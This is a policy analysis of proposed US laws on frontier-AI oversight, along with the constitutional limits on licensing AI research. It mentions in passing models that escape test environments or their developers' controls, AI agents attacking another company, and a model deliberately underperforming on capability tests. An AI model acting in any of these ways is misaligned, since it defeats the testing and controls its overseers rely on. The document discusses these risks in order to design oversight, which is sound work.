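| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for larger ones in the July version | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
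| Internal use | Risk reports in the July version | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal use |
| Permission before release | No | Yes | No general licence, but tests come first |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders almost immediately |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its treatment of the states made it harmful overall. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill with four colleagues on 23 July.

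Under the July bill, a developer would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time it deployed the model. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 30-day violation could therefore cost a developer $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

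Under the July bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that check AI developers, rather than the developers themselves, and could revoke those licences. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that officials could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. That power might have let them act in August, when the invented company's model learned to hack halfway through training.

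The regulator looked fragile. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions created the under secretary's post. The under secretary would have had to write the rules on developers' frameworks, testers' conflicts of interest and what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

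Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system for advanced models, which would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. It is closer to approving medicines than to licensing laboratories, because it covers permission to release a model. If the final law did not further restrict internal use, a company could keep a powerful model for its own research without permission. Schiff has also supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies. In September he argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that legislation was needed to apply this to every company.

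The SAFE AI Act would regulate the development process most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This would probably make it easier for Hugging Face to recover its losses from OpenAI after an attack like the one in July.

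Rep. Sara Jacobs of California said that companies now write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft is close to what a coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), requested in a September letter to Senate leaders. The letter called for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

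### Limiting how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" as well. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is the easier kind to check. Suppose a company trained its last model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and agrees not to exceed 6 × 10²⁶ in the following year. An inspector could compare that promise with the data centre's records before the training run finished. But if the company then found a training method that needed a quarter as much computation, its next model could be far more capable without exceeding the limit.

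A limit on capabilities would cover that case, but only after the company had trained and tested the model. It would also need a fair measure of ability, and a company could deliberately make its model do badly on the test. Officials would probably need both kinds of limit, plus a rule for handling models that turn out to be too capable.

The oversight requirement has the same weakness as a ban on self-improving AI, since a company could leave a person in charge in name only. CAISI could reduce this problem with specific rules, such as requiring a named researcher to read the results of one set of experiments before agents start the next, or forbidding agents to change training code until a person has reviewed the change.

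A larger problem is that most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, the delayed parts would start in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might become able to improve itself without human help in 2027. If that happens, the limits meant to control it would not yet be in force.

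### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that Politico obtained the confidential draft and published a report about it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

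The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to give the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

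When officials suspend a laboratory's select agent certificate, the laboratory stops work immediately and can appeal afterwards. But under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use while the government argued its case, unless a judge granted a quick temporary order. The judge would probably know little about AI, and the company would know far more about the model than the officials trying to stop it.

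Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. The companies they examined could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what makes a model safe. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

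Hashim acknowledges some improvements over the July version of the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security and some means of dealing with escaped models and automated research. He also sees why Anthropic might want a judge involved, since the executive branch has targeted the company. A judge's involvement is the best argument for the draft. When the department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, members of Congress had to ask what evidence it had, a question a court would have required it to answer.

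A law could protect companies from arbitrary orders while still letting officials act quickly. For instance, it might let them stop a model for 30 days but require them to justify anything longer to a judge. Anthropic told Politico that its draft contained "sensible policies", but after the criticism its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft.

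### Speed, secrecy and expertise

The current informal system is fast. Within about five weeks of the executive order, officials had held back a major model and then cleared it. They can also change their criteria as models improve, without waiting for Congress to update a compute threshold.

Officials have good reason to keep their tests secret, but they can still publish the rules. The government publishes the select agent list and explains how to appeal, while laboratories keep their security plans confidential. When the rules are unpublished, a company can't be sure whether it has complied, and outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed them. A developer on good terms with the White House might also get an easy review.

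Every version of the system depends on the evaluators' expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the strength of a pre-release check depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two, as long as Congress pays for it. Without that funding, evaluators inside the companies could end up relying on company staff to explain what they are looking at.

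Common objections are that a review would delay American companies and that Chinese developers would catch up. If a Chinese competitor is eight months behind, a 30-day review would shorten the American company's commercial lead by only an eighth. The company could continue its research with the same model while officials test it. Limits on capability growth would slow the research itself, and a Chinese company would not have to follow them. The argument for such limits is therefore much stronger if China adopts similar ones, or if the danger comes mainly from the leading company's own models.

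### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the three proposals is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The original FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Democrats will then control Congress, which helps these proposals because Democrats wrote most of them. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Sponsors will therefore need Republican support, and the SAFE AI Act has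 only one Republican supporter so far.

That support would most likely require a limit on state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Democrats who have just dropped the idea of overriding state laws may have to decide how much federal power would justify accepting it.

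A law requiring outside testing and incident reports, with some emergency power to stop a model, has a reasonable chance of passing in 2027, because even Anthropic's draft contains a weak version of it. Compulsory approval before release is less likely, and a licence to develop frontier models is less likely still. Until Congress acts, federal review will depend mainly on an executive order that this president or the next can withdraw at any time.

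## Would American courts allow a licence for AI research?

If Congress passed a licensing law, AI companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts make it much harder for the government to stop researchers from publishing than to regulate how they work. They would probably strike down a ban on publishing AI research, but uphold a permit requirement for training large models if Congress drafted it carefully. A requirement to vet staff would be even more likely to survive.

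Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government order or permit system that stops speech before publication. The test courts apply depends on what a rule restricts.

| Type of rule | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Order against a particular publication | It would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Government loses |
| Rule that singles out speech for its subject or opinion | Strict scrutiny: a compelling purpose, and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it | Government usually loses |
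| Rule with another purpose that also limits speech | Intermediate scrutiny: an important purpose, and limits not much broader than necessary | Government often wins |
| Ordinary business regulation | A legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it | Government nearly always wins |

Permit systems for speech have to meet further conditions, which the Supreme Court set in a 1965 case about film censorship. Officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must prove that the refusal is justified. The Court has since relaxed these conditions for permits that do not depend on what the speaker wants to say, such as permits for large gatherings in a park.

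### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design of nuclear weapons unless officials have declassified them. Such information is "born secret", meaning that the restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, said his information was already public.

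In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication of disputed passages of a magazine article. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously damage press freedom, but that mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren wrote that this case was different, most importantly because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing nuclear data.

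No higher court ruled on his decision. After a newspaper published similar information that September, the government dropped the case, and the Seventh Circuit, the regional appeals court, dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Progressive ran the article in its November issue. The main precedent for born-secret research is therefore one trial judge's temporary order, which does not bind other courts.

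Applying Warren's comparison to AI is also risky. He had good evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but he gave more weight to the size of the possible disaster than to its likelihood. By the same reasoning, a government could suppress any paper that somebody plausibly linked to human extinction.

### Encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and a short computer program. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, because its rules treated encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995.

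Four years later, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), he won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a mathematician's equations. Cryptographers used it to explain ideas precisely, so the court treated it as speech and the licence as a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not go to court.

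The majority stressed that it was not calling all software speech. It also distinguished the export licence from a building permit. Officials could misuse building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but because everyone who builds needs a permit, permits are poorly suited to censorship. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was more like a building tool than speech, because most people wanted it only to keep their messages secret.

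This ruling is no longer a precedent, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), says a government lawyer had told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules.

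In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, much as it protects a musical score that most people cannot read. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but told him the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The decision is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

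The court in Junger's case added that judges should consider what the code can do when they decide how far the government may regulate it. It suggested intermediate scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence was lawful, because the rules had changed. Junger then settled, as he explains in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. Neither his case nor Bernstein's left a binding appeal ruling that struck down a licence for encryption software.

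### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licence for AI models is likely to survive a court challenge if Congress drafts it well, but that a law making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, but they acknowledge that the courts would not accept everything they might want.

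They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as an argument. They compare weights to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. The Bernstein opinion covered only source code, so it would not settle this point even if it were still in force. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free speech protections into any licence for them.

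Mark and Scher recommend clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. A judge might still apply strict scrutiny, because officials would test a model partly by reading what it writes. A rule against releasing a model that explains how to make a biological weapon restricts text on a particular subject. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

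This would not be enough to justify keeping research secret. The government would need hard evidence that a particular publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm, and Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. The evidence of danger has grown since they wrote, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company. That attack would hardly justify banning a paper on training methods, because too many steps separate such a paper from an attack. The government would have a stronger case for keeping the unpublished weaknesses in encryption secret, because officials could tell a judge which systems an attacker might break. That case would weaken as those systems moved to new encryption.

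Recent rulings mostly favour regulators. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit considered a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns to unlicensed people (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, 2026). Defense Distributed, which publishes gun designs, lost because it had not explained what ideas its files conveyed. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme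 Court to resolve what they describe as a split between the appeals courts.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that used weights only to run a chatbot would have a weak claim to protection, but a university that published weights so others could study how a model reasons would have a better one.

### Is training a form of speech?

A developer could argue that training a model is expressive, so requiring a permit to train is as suspect as requiring one to publish. Engineers choose which texts a model learns from and which answers to reward, much as editors choose the contents of an encyclopaedia. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a similar choice, a social media company's selection of which posts to show, as expression. Experiments also produce the knowledge that papers report, and in 2011 the Court described creating information, as well as spreading it, as speech.

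The free-speech argument is convincing against a rule that depends on what the developer wants the model to output. If officials could refuse a permit because a model's answers would favour one political party, they would be censoring it. The argument is much weaker against a rule that applies to every training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever the data. A reporter's investigation is also protected, but she may not break into a laboratory to conduct it. The select agent rules have restricted biologists' experiments for more than 20 years, and no court appears to have struck them down as a restraint on speech.

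A training permit would be less general than a building permit, because it would apply only to AI and only to a few large developers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a handful of big newspapers. The Court worried that a government could use such a tax to punish its critics. An AI company could make the same complaint about a high compute or spending threshold. The government could reply that the largest models carry special dangers and that exempting small firms is meant to help them, but it would need evidence. A court might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to a training permit even if it doubted that training was speech.

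### Who has the power to create a licence?

An agency cannot create a licensing system unless Congress has given it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power station emissions in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A compulsory licence for the country's leading AI companies would almost certainly count as a major question. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

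*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that existing laws could support parts of a licensing system but not a comprehensive one.

| Existing power | What it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: collecting information | Compulsory reports on training runs, tests and security | Officials learn about a model but cannot refuse permission |
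| Defense Production Act: allocating scarce goods | In theory, chips only for companies that meet safety conditions | Nobody has used the power since the Cold War, and never in this way |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Shared safety standards or an agreed pause, with a defence against antitrust claims | Companies must agree |
| Export controls | Licences before certain foreigners receive chips, software or technical data | They generally do not cover published material |
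| Funding conditions | Safety rules for organisations that take federal money | Others can ignore them |
| Consumer protection law | Action against companies that mislead customers about safety | No general power to approve research |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on large models. Critics said a law about production could not justify restrictions. The institute found that argument legally doubtful, although it considered permanent reporting in peacetime unusual. When the institute wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so the Act's powers depend on renewal by Congress. Mark and Scher think the Act is too risky a basis for a licence. The voluntary agreements it allows deserve more attention, because competitors who fear antitrust suits could use them to coordinate a slowdown without any new law.

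Export controls have had the largest practical effect. Masnick (2026) writes in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that the June controls led Anthropic to shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Congress exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a licence based on export controls would have one of the faults that the Ninth Circuit found in 1999. If the administration's unpublished review framework became compulsory, it would have another of those faults, a lack of clear criteria.

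A new law would also have to let the regulator act quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With 60 days for comment, that makes eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from both the review and the comment period. Dropping the review seems reasonable, but public comment helps an agency find mistakes and explain its choices, and courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not explained properly. Congress could instead let the regulator issue urgent rules immediately and take comments afterwards.

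### What a refused applicant is owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to follow due process before taking away someone's liberty or property. This normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is needed by weighing the importance of what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government.

A company applying for its first licence has a weaker claim to a hearing than one that already holds a licence. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended had no right to a hearing, because nothing had promised him another year. The wording of an AI law would therefore matter. A company that meets the law's conditions would be entitled to a licence if officials "must" grant one, but could only hope for one if they "may". But wide discretion would weaken the government's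 case if a judge decided that the licence affected speech.

Someone who already holds a licence is usually entitled to a hearing before losing it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a crash without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. But in an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Court let Chicago destroy spoiled food and hear the owner's objections later. An AI regulator could probably stop a training run immediately if a model were escaping its controls, as long as the company got a prompt hearing afterwards.

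### Three rules in court

If Congress banned publication of a training method that halves the computation a model needs, courts would probably strike down the ban, because it restricts speech directly and the harm would depend on what readers later did. A temporary ban on publishing a working attack against encryption still in use would have a better chance. The government could also restrict publication less directly, through secrecy agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. If AI researchers needed clearances to work with government secrets, they would probably have to sign similar agreements, but a court might be less willing to enforce one that covered discoveries made entirely with private money.

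Suppose a company needs a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Officials have 30 days to check its security and testing plans, and must justify a refusal in court. This rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if Congress clearly authorised it and the government could show that large runs pose a real danger. It would be vulnerable to challenge if officials could refuse a permit because a model might be "harmful to society", since that could include opinions in its output. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that the owner of the data centre could need a separate licence. Rules on buildings and chips have even less to do with speech, so Congress could put many of the security requirements there.

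**Requiring vetted staff and inspections.** A law could require any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI to vet everyone who can copy its weights and to admit federal inspectors. Free speech would be a minor issue unless the law also stopped staff from talking about safety. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed background checks on contractors at a NASA laboratory, including questions about drug treatment. It has also held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, but a judge might expect people to get a fair appeal if the government shut them out of private work.

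The inspections raise a different problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court allows surprise inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, and in 2015 it refused to add hotels to the list. AI companies have no comparable history of regulation. Congress could avoid most of this problem by letting inspectors get a warrant quickly, without having to show that they suspect a crime.
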